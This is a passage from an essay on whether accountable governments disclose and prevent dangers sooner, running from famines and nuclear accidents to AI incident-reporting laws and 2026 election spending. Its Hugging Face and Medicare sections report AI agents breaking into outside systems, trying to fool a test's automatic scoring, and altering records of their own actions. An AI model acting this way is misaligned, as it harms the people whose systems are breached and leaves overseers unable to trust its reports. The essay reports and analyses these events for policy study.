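The studies also mostly concern services that benefit people at home, so they reveal little about whether accountable governments protect foreigners. Research on war gives some reason to doubt that they do. Tudor finds strong evidence that democracies rarely or never fight one another, but they are at least as likely as other states to go to war against autocracies. Whatever restrains democracies at home and with each other therefore doesn't reliably restrain them towards a rival like China.

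For AI safety, the evidence on extreme outcomes may matter more than the evidence on averages because, as with other weakest-link goods, the least careful country can endanger all the others. Growth rates in Millemaci and colleagues' data vary nearly twice as much among autocracies as among democracies, and Tudor finds that autocracies are more prone to both sudden booms and large collapses. If AI policy varies as widely among autocracies as their economic performance does, the worst autocratic governments would still put the world in danger even if the best were very careful.

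## How dangers are hidden or disclosed

The studies of health, schooling and roads concern problems that governments already knew about. With AI, only a few engineers may know about a danger, and a government willing to pay to prevent it cannot act until somebody reports it. The last premise of the case for accountable government is that accountable governments learn about dangers sooner than other governments do, and let the public learn about them sooner too.

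### From a fault to its correction

Before anyone corrects a hidden fault, someone has to notice and report it, and a superior has to believe the report. If the organisation still does nothing, someone outside has to hear about the fault. Then a person with the power to act has to do so.

Suppose each of these five steps succeeds nine times in ten. Then all five succeed 59 percent of the time. If fear of punishment leaves only a 20 percent chance that an employee reports the fault, the chance that all five succeed falls to 13 percent. Making the other four steps perfect would raise it only to 20 percent.

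Whistleblower laws help at the reporting step by protecting employees from dismissal. A free press, courts and a legislature mostly help later, by giving information other routes out of the organisation. Reporters can publish what a manager ignored, courts can order a company to hand over documents, and legislators can summon its executives. If each route works half the time, independently of the others, at least one will work about 88 percent of the time. Where a single party controls all three, they tend to fail together, and fear can stop a warning before it reaches any of them, as when police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor for warning colleagues about Covid-19.

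Secrecy can keep dangers hidden in a democracy too. It can make telling an outsider a crime, and it can leave each employee knowing too little to recognise a danger.

### Famines and newspapers

The economist Amartya Sen made the best-known argument that free countries find out about disasters in time. In *Development as Freedom* (1999) he observed that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy. Famines kill the poor but not rulers, so a ruler who faces no elections, opposition or critical press suffers little if one happens, while an elected government expects to be punished for it. Prevention is also fairly cheap, because a famine rarely affects more than 5 to 10 percent of the population and a government can usually stop it by giving those people paid work or food.

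Sen also argues that censorship can mislead the government as well as the public. During the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1961, which by his estimate killed close to 30 million people, local officials reported inflated harvests to please their superiors, and no newspaper was free to contradict them. At the height of the famine, the government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. In British-ruled Bengal in 1943, the government played down a famine until *The Statesman*, a Calcutta newspaper, published photographs of the dying and attacked official policy.

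Critics, including the political scientist Olivier Rubin, have challenged Amartya Sen's claim that democracies never have famines. Rubin points to Bihar in India in 1966, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people starved under elected governments. How much these cases weaken Sen's claim depends on how many deaths make a famine and how well a government must work to qualify as a democracy. At the least, they suggest that democracies strongly tend to avoid famines but don't always succeed.

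Sen himself identified a limit that matters more for AI, which is that a free press is better at exposing visible emergencies than gradual harm. Independent India prevented famines but tolerated chronic undernourishment, which killed people slowly and drew little press coverage. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, more additional people died in India every eight years or so than had died in China's famine. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers would make the news, but a slow decline in how well engineers understand their own models might not. Publicity also works quickly against famine because people know how to relieve it, but they don't yet know how to make very advanced AI safe.

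### Chernobyl and Three Mile Island

Some Soviet engineers already knew about the fault that began the Chernobyl accident, the worst in the history of nuclear power. Reactors of this type shut down by lowering control rods into the core, but because of the rods' design, lowering them from their highest position could briefly increase the reaction. Engineers saw this in 1983 during tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. According to *INSAG-7* (1992), a review for the International Atomic Energy Agency, the design organisation notified others and planned changes but did not make them, and the operators' instructions never explained the danger. When the Chernobyl operators pressed the emergency shutdown button on 26 April 1986, they triggered the same effect.

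Authorities then delayed warning the public. They did not begin to evacuate Pripyat, the town of nearly 50,000 people beside the plant, until about 36 hours after the explosion. The Soviet government announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden had detected the fallout. In the following weeks, children drank milk contaminated with radioactive iodine. A United Nations scientific committee later counted more than 6,000 cases of thyroid cancer among people exposed as children or teenagers, and attributed a substantial share of them to that iodine. Prompt warnings about milk would have prevented some of these cases.

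Secrecy also distorted the investigation. Soviet experts who reported to the agency in Vienna in August 1986 mainly blamed the operators, and the agency's advisers at first accepted this. *INSAG-7* corrected this six years later, giving far more weight to the reactor's design.

The American accident at Three Mile Island, on 28 March 1979, also followed a missed warning. In September 1977 a valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread their instruments had turned off emergency cooling water. That reactor was running at low power and escaped damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both plants, warned colleagues in writing that the same mistake at full power could damage the core, and asked the company to send operators new instructions. Thirteen months after the warning, the operators at Three Mile Island still had no new instructions.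 They made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

So in both countries an engineer's knowledge did not reach the control room. A free press and elections did not help, because nobody outside the organisations knew to ask. The two countries differed in what happened after the accidents. In the United States, a local radio station reported trouble at the plant within about five hours, although the operating company's early statements were too reassuring. President Carter appointed an independent commission, which questioned company staff and regulators under oath and published its report that October. The commission traced the warning from Davis-Besse through the company and criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for failing to learn from earlier incidents. The NRC set up an office to analyse operating data from all plants and tightened requirements for training and emergency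 planning, while the industry founded an institute to inspect its members.

Three Mile Island did much less harm than Chernobyl because a strong containment building held in most of the radioactivity, and Chernobyl had nothing comparable. A fairer test of openness is how quickly each country learned from its accident. The United States had a public account of the causes in seven months, while the Soviet account was still misleading after several years.

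### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

Sweden could detect the Chernobyl accident because radioactive fallout crossed its border. A danger that stays inside a country is easier to deny. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB seized hospital records, but two local pathologists secretly kept tissue samples and notes.

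The leak raised questions about whether the Soviet Union was keeping its promise to other countries under the Biological Weapons Convention, which it had helped to found. The treaty, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union was meanwhile expanding a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. When the United States asked about Sverdlovsk, the Soviet government repeated its story about meat, and some Western scientists, including the American biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible.

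President Boris Yeltsin, who had led the Communist Party in the region at the time of the outbreak, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused it. Meselson was then able to investigate in the city. He and his colleagues reported in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, a pattern that contaminated meat could not explain. The evidence had been available for 13 years to anyone free to ask families in the city where their relatives had been.

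There is strong reason to discount safety promises from governments that allow no independent checks at home. Foreigners can verify an open country's promises partly by reading its newspapers, court records and budgets. With a closed country, they need formal inspections much more, but closed countries are also the most likely to refuse them. Verification is even harder for AI, because a dangerous training run doesn't leave evidence such as radioactive fallout or a line of graves.

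American openness about biological weapons has limits too. In 2001 *The New York Times* revealed secret biodefence projects that included building and testing a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The government maintained that the work was defensive and therefore legal. That same year it rejected a draft agreement that would have added international inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. But reporters had uncovered the projects within a few years, and the Soviet Union had no equivalent check.

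### Secrecy under elected governments

The Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion, and most members of Congress who voted for the money did not know what it was for. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation of waste in war spending, asked about the project's huge factories. The Secretary of War persuaded him to drop the matter. A handful of congressional leaders received a briefing in 1944. Truman learned the details only in April 1945, after he had become president. The government had a serious wartime reason for this secrecy, but the secrecy also kept almost everyone outside the project from questioning its risks, and a secret AI project would have the same weakness.

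The secrecy continued in peacetime. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the Manhattan Project and its successor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body retains it, largely without their informed consent. In an April 1947 memorandum, the AEC told officials to withhold documents about human experiments that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The agency was now using secrecy to protect itself from the American public as well as to keep information from the Soviet Union.

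In December 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission and the Air Force released radioactive iodine from the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium production. The release came to roughly 8,000 curies, several hundred times as much radioactive iodine as escaped at Three Mile Island. Nobody told the people living downwind. They learned of it in 1986, when residents and local journalists pressed the government into releasing thousands of pages of documents.

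The plutonium patients had to wait even longer. Accounts of the experiments appeared in the 1970s and 1980s but attracted little attention until 1993, when the reporter Eileen Welsome named several of the patients in the *Albuquerque Tribune*. President Clinton then appointed an Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which published its findings in 1995. Most of the patients had died by the time Clinton apologised on behalf of the government.

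These cases weaken the idea that accountable governments reveal dangers sooner. The Hanford release stayed secret for 37 years. The cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak stayed secret for 13, and Soviet officials admitted it only as their state was collapsing. But in the United States, residents, reporters and a later government could expose earlier officials without a change of regime. Such exposure is valuable when a danger persists for decades and people can still act on what they learn, but far less useful against an AI system that could do irreversible harm in weeks.

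Institutional design explains some of the American failure. Congress had told the AEC to both promote and regulate nuclear energy, so every safety problem the agency disclosed made nuclear energy harder to promote. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave regulation to the new NRC. A government that both funds a national AI champion and judges the safety of its models would have the same conflict of interest.

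### The attack on Hugging Face

AI companies now have incidents of their own to disclose. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, had informed law enforcement and did not know whose model was responsible.

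OpenAI did not know either. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer to find out whether the intruder had taken OpenAI's data. On 20 July it found evidence that its own agents, which it had been testing, had carried out the attack, and it said so publicly a day later. The long delay occurred inside the company before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, and it disclosed the attack quickly after that.

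*OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) says that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June and that staff on duty decided the test could continue. Two weeks later the agents attacked Hugging Face. As with the engineer's warning before Three Mile Island, people noticed and reported the problem, but nobody with the power to act treated it as urgent.

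Most of these details come from a 37-page report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a 91-page analysis that changed the public's understanding of the incident. It found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that earlier accounts had suggested one or two. The analysis also found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how a test's automatic scoring worked, so that they could fool it. The press had reported that they were trying to steal the test's answers, but METR and Redwood found that they could already produce those. The agents had also altered records of their own actions.

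That last finding makes disclosure harder in a new way. When an AI system can change its own logs, even an honest company may pass on a false account. Investigators at Three Mile Island did not face this problem, because a reactor can't edit its instrument readings. A company that wants to notice problems therefore needs records that its models can't alter.

OpenAI set limits on the outside review. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that METR and Redwood would publish the terms of their engagement, so readers could see how much access they had. The two groups received about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July, although the trouble had begun in May. METR thanked OpenAI and called the arrangement an excellent precedent. A letter to OpenAI from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) was more critical, citing a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had dictated the terms. The letter also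 pointed out that other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Those researchers suggested that OpenAI had learned of the site by June and cut off its agents' access. If so, OpenAI had known about a related problem for months without disclosing it.

The letter also quoted an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. The reporter, the outside researchers and the senator each added something that OpenAI's own report had left out or played down, but none of them could compel the company to answer. The senator's letter was a request, with no penalty for missing its deadline of 24 September. Representative Casar's office complained that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs, and asked for a full congressional investigation.

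State officials have stronger powers. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and California's has sued the company. Two commentators quoted by Common Dreams want a permanent federal investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines air crashes and can demand documents and testimony. They object that everyone who had examined the Hugging Face attack did so with OpenAI's consent. Their complaint is fair, and it matters most for the most embarrassing accidents, because a company then has the strongest reason to refuse consent.

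### The Australian Medicare portal

Hugging Face's announcement led to the discovery of a breach in Australia. While reviewing old training runs in response to that attack, OpenAI found that one of its agents had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the agent had not accessed personal health records. The agent had seen statistics that were not public.

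The two disclosures went very differently.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 8 to 13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI recognised its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| The victim found out | By 16 July, through its own monitoring | 11 September, from an email that OpenAI had sent the day before |
| The public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | Less than two weeks before 6 October |

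Hugging Face took about a week to discover the intrusion, and the Australian government took 84 days. OpenAI knew for 29 of those days and said nothing. It then emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. No one read the email for almost 36 hours.

Even then the news spread slowly within the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. They show that the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. They also show government staff worrying that OpenAI might announce it before the government was ready, which suggests that even a government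 accountable to voters wants to control when the public learns of a danger.

By then, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and conceded that it should have given notice with partial information. He also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and it has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents.

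That concession weakens any simple version of the premise. The company discovered the breach itself, rather than learning of it from a journalist, court, regulator or whistleblower, and chose to disclose it. Parliament made OpenAI explain the delay in public and, through the released documents, exposed the government's own slow response. Both may shorten the next delay. But the hearing depended partly on goodwill, since OpenAI is an American company, and its head, Sam Altman, declined to attend.

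Publicity seems to have encouraged other disclosures. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta each revealed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. A company risks less by admitting to a problem that its competitors are known to share.

### What reporting laws require

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, was supposed to bring such incidents to the government's attention. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. Developers send incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They usually have 15 days to report, but only 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial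 Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

The Hugging Face attack did not count as one. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Mission Local) that Jonathan Snow, an official of the emergency office, told a legislative hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold". Besides deaths and injuries, the law covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. With thresholds this high, regulators collect evidence about disasters but not about most of the near misses that could help prevent them, as the one at Davis-Besse could have helped prevent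 the accident at Three Mile Island.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI now wants the state's law widened to require monitoring for serious incidents while models are still in training or testing. New York has passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, allows five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Australia is also considering compulsory reporting.

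*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) names whistleblower protection among the key instruments for increasing transparency. The law forbids a company to punish protected employees who disclose a catastrophic danger, lets them sue if it does, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection is narrow. It applies to employees whose work concerns the risk of critical incidents, and to reports they make to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people in the company. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger gets less protection, and the law doesn't protect anyone who goes to a newspaper. The EU's AI Act relies on the Union's general whistleblower rules, which can protect public disclosure when official channels have failed.

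Penalties under the California law reach $1 million per violation, which is little for a company with billions in revenue. Some invented figures again suggest that the chance of exposure matters more. Suppose disclosing an incident costs a company $20 million in lost business, and hiding it costs $100 million if the truth comes out. A company that cares only about money will disclose if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 20 percent. Adding a $1 million fine lowers that threshold to 19.8 percent. A protected whistleblower, a well-monitored victim or a persistent reporter can change the decision by raising the chance of exposure from, say, 10 percent to 40 percent. Reporting rules therefore work badly alone, since a company can ignore a duty that nobody else is in a position to enforce.

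Harsh punishment after disclosure can discourage companies from reporting incidents. If admitting to an incident cost the company $50 million, it would stay silent unless it thought exposure more likely than not. American aviation deals with this problem by having pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA removes identifying details and publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator also waives penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. An AI regulator could offer similar leniency for early reports and keep its most severe penalties for concealment.

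### Dangerous details and confidential oversight

Publishing details of AI dangers can help people cause harm, whereas an account of a famine cannot help anybody cause another one. A detailed account of how an AI agent broke into a server can help the next attacker, and test results can show someone who wants to make a pathogen which model would help most. A society that published everything its safety testers learned might create some of the danger it was trying to prevent, so a government that can keep secrets has an advantage here.

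Accountable governments can have most of that advantage too, because they can inform an overseer without informing the public. California exempts incident reports from its public records law but lets officials share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). From 2027, the state's emergency office must also publish an annual summary without identifying details. Software companies have a similar custom. Whoever finds a security weakness tells the maker privately and publishes it after a fixed period, often 90 days, so that users can install a fix first. Hugging Face fixed its weaknesses before describing them publicly.

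Withholding too much can hurt defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company used a freely available model on its own computers instead. This is a reason to give trusted investigators special access, which requires somebody to decide whom to trust.

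Confidential oversight has failed before. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, had access to the agency's secrets, but most of its members were enthusiastic about nuclear energy and seldom used what they knew to challenge the agency. Voters couldn't correct this because they didn't know what the committee was failing to challenge. A government can reduce that risk by publishing facts that wouldn't help an attacker: that an incident occurred, when the company knew, whom it told and what it changed. Nearly all the information that embarrassed OpenAI and the Australian government in the Medicare case was of this kind.

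## Whether elections produce preventive AI policy

Even when the public knows about a danger, an elected government may get little credit for preventing it, because voters can't see a disaster that didn't happen. The best evidence on whether voters reward prevention comes from American spending on natural disasters, and it is discouraging.

### Votes for relief but not for preparedness

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares how American counties voted in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in each county over the three years before each vote. It separates relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake plans. The analysis controls for lasting differences between counties, national swings between elections, and each county's previous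 vote.

Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person added about 0.8 percentage points to the vote for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, although each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The federal government spent far more on the policy that won votes, averaging $3.05 billion a year for relief and $195 million for preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

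The $15 is an average, and an additional project would probably have saved less than the ones the government had already chosen. But even at a fifth of the average return, more preparedness would have been worth paying for.

Healy and Malhotra found that short terms were a poor explanation for the result, because voters ignored even projects that a president had started and finished within one term. Voters also rewarded large projects no more than small ones. It mattered more who received the money. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, but not relief that helped a whole community, such as clearing debris. This counts against selectorate theory, which predicts that leaders with large coalitions will win support through public goods. It is also a bad sign for AI safety, which involves no direct payments to voters.

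A disaster can make prevention popular for a while. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, 64 percent of California voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, which experts had been urging before the storm. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding the city. By mid-2008, only 2 percent named flood protection their top concern.

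### Whether the fault lies with voters

The political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty use a formal model to show that even sensible voters may withhold credit for prevention if they can't tell useful projects from wasteful ones. But anyone can see that people need help after a flood. Voters could therefore value prevention and still fail to reward the politicians who fund it.

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, tested how information affects support for disaster prevention. They asked 2,618 Americans about a dam that would reduce flood damage by $20 million, and randomly set its price at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. In another experiment they varied what people learned about how well prevention works. People were more likely to support prevention if it seemed effective and cost less. Living through a disaster had no consistent effect on support,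 which weakens the hope that AI accidents will lead their victims to demand precautions.

Politicians may also misjudge the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, which found more support for preparedness than legislators typically assume. This study and Bechtel and Mannino's measured opinions, while Healy and Malhotra's measured votes, so their findings are compatible. People may favour prevention when someone explains its costs and benefits, but seldom hear that explanation before an election.

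Governments can try to make prevention visible. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters with the help of local businesses and leaders. Healy and Malhotra found that the Democratic vote held up 1.9 points better in those places than elsewhere between 1996 and 2000, though they could not rule out other explanations. The next administration cancelled the scheme on the day of an earthquake near Seattle, where local preparations were thought to have limited the damage. An AI regulator could publish the dangerous faults that its tests had caught. Some democracies instead give preventive work to independent agencies, so that it depends less on the next election.

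AI regulation also differs from flood control in who pays. Taxpayers pay for a levee, whereas a rule that developers must test their models mainly costs the developers. This makes the rule easy for a politician to support, but gives a few rich companies a strong reason to fight it.

### Organised companies and a scattered public

Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why such companies often win. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $200 million each and save 300 million Americans $10 each. The country would gain $3 billion at a cost of $1 billion. But each company would be willing to spend up to $200 million to block the rule, while a citizen who gave up a day to campaign for it would lose more than the $10 she stood to gain. If other people campaigned and the rule passed, she would get the $10 anyway.

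The same logic explains why opponents of data centres have organised so well. A data centre's noise and water use mainly affect the area around it, so its neighbours are also a small group with much at stake. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) describes how Barry Blankenship began leading a resistance group in Trenton, Ohio, after developers proposed two projects near his home. An AI-made pandemic would threaten everyone, so no particular town has a reason to organise against it.

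Safety advocates have found money elsewhere. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action had raised $80 million to support candidates who want more government oversight of AI, and that half of it came from Anthropic. Public First is a network of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Whether Anthropic gives out of conviction or commercial interest, the public has no control over its donations, and the company could stop making them.

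In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that voters hardly steer policy. In their account, most people vote out of loyalty to a party or social group and then adopt its opinions, while others punish incumbents for events that no government could control. Their best-known example is a series of shark attacks off New Jersey in 1916, which they think reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote share by about 3 percentage points in the beach counties. If they are right, voters can replace a government without giving the new one any direction on AI policy.

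Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall later checked every fatal shark attack in American history and found little evidence that they hurt presidents at the polls. Healy and Malhotra's results also suggest that voters are less blind than Achen and Bartels fear, since the government's response to disaster damage affected the vote but the damage itself had no clear effect.

The fight over data centres is a new test of whether people simply take their opinions from their party. President Trump strongly supports data centres, yet 52 percent of Republicans in an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults opposed building them in their own communities, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Some Republican politicians then moved towards the voters' position. Governor Greg Abbott had wanted Texas to be the "epicenter of AI development", but Nazzaro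 and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that he announced the state would stop issuing permits for them. The campaign group Public Citizen found that Texas was still issuing some. Voters did influence their leaders here, though part of what they got was an announcement that the state had not fully carried out. People may also be more ready to form their own view of a data centre near their home than of how a laboratory tests its models.

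### What the states have required

American law on AI safety has come mostly from the states. In 2024 the California legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, and let the state sue over catastrophic harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it after heavy lobbying by AI companies. A year later he signed the milder Senate Bill 53. In November 2026 he proposed that the state should be able to order emergency shutdowns, which takes up part of the bill he had vetoed.

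New York's RAISE Act also became weaker before it became law. The legislature's version would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. Illinois has also passed laws against more familiar harms, including workplace discrimination and therapy by chatbot.

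| | What it requires | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| **California**, Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish how they handle catastrophic risk, report critical incidents and not punish protected whistleblowers | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| **New York**, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones; a new state office oversees developers |
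| **Illinois**, laws of 2024 and 2025 | Employers must not use AI in ways that discriminate, and must tell workers when it plays a part in decisions such as hiring; nobody may offer therapy by AI | Workers can complain to the state's human rights agency; fines for AI therapy reach $10,000 |
| **White House accord**, September 2026 | Six companies promise internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | None |

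California adopted its law before AI agents had broken into Hugging Face or anyone else's computers. This shows that an elected government can legislate before the harm occurs, contrary to the most pessimistic view of elections. But the law cost taxpayers little and was tolerable for companies, because it mainly requires them to disclose what they do. The Illinois laws protect people who can often recognise that an employer or a chatbot has harmed them, so voters can see the laws' benefits more easily.

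### Federal moves against state laws

The federal government has spent much of this period trying to preempt, or override, state AI laws. The first attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The administration then acted without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists its moves:

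- In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones.
- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

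None of these is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state laws. They may still have had an effect. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with one based on giving notice. EPIC says the new law lacks many of the original safety and testing requirements.

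Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a compromise drafted in Congress by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The two introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who wants his state to require safety plans and incident reports, objected to a three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a December event covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

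Trump signed the White House accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September, after a summer of attacks by AI agents and five weeks before the midterm elections. The accord fits the pattern in disaster spending, since voters can easily see a signing ceremony but not the quality of an auditor's work. Trump can't run for a third term, so voters who disliked his AI policy could only punish his party.

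### Campaign money and the defeat of Alex Bores

Voters did punish the governing party in November 2026, though for many reasons. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' new majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Two networks of super PACs had tried to influence what those majorities would do about AI. Public First favours stricter regulation. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light federal rules to replace state ones. The figures come from NDTV Profit, which noted that two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

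| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 17 | 48 |
| Candidates elected | 10 (59 percent) | 41 (85 percent) |

The side that wanted less regulation seems to have done better, but many of its candidates were running in safe seats. Suppose a group supports 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and eight who each have an even chance. It can expect 42 winners even if its money changes nothing. *WIRED* found that most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The group had spent more than $4 million on one of them, Darline Graham, a Republican senator in heavily Republican South Carolina.

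Money can also buy influence without changing who wins. In a safe seat, the real contest is the primary, where a party chooses its candidate. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that Leading the Future pledged $1.5 million to three candidates facing primaries in reliably Republican districts. A new member of Congress may remember that help, but it doesn't guarantee agreement. The group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI regulation.

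Advertisements can also win a seat without persuading voters about AI. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes one for a Texas candidate that praised him as a "Trump conservative" and never mentioned AI directly. Voters who responded to it were not endorsing light regulation, so the result is little evidence of what they wanted on AI.

The clearest fight over AI safety was the June primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and when he lost, he blamed AI "oligarchs". But Public First had spent $15 million supporting him, so money alone is a weak explanation for his loss. Weigel (2025) observed early in the campaign, in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, that the industry's attack helped Bores by making him better known.

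His defeat could still discourage other legislators, who might not want to become the next target. The industry also faced setbacks after the primary, when OpenAI employees protested and Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million. But two other legislators who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in the House with help from Public First.

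An industry group can block a federal bill without majority support in Congress. A bill has to pass both chambers and avoid a presidential veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election. The Democrats have 56 seats. The same obstacles have also helped safety advocates, because they make it just as hard for Congress to override state laws.

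### Safety, electricity bills and the president

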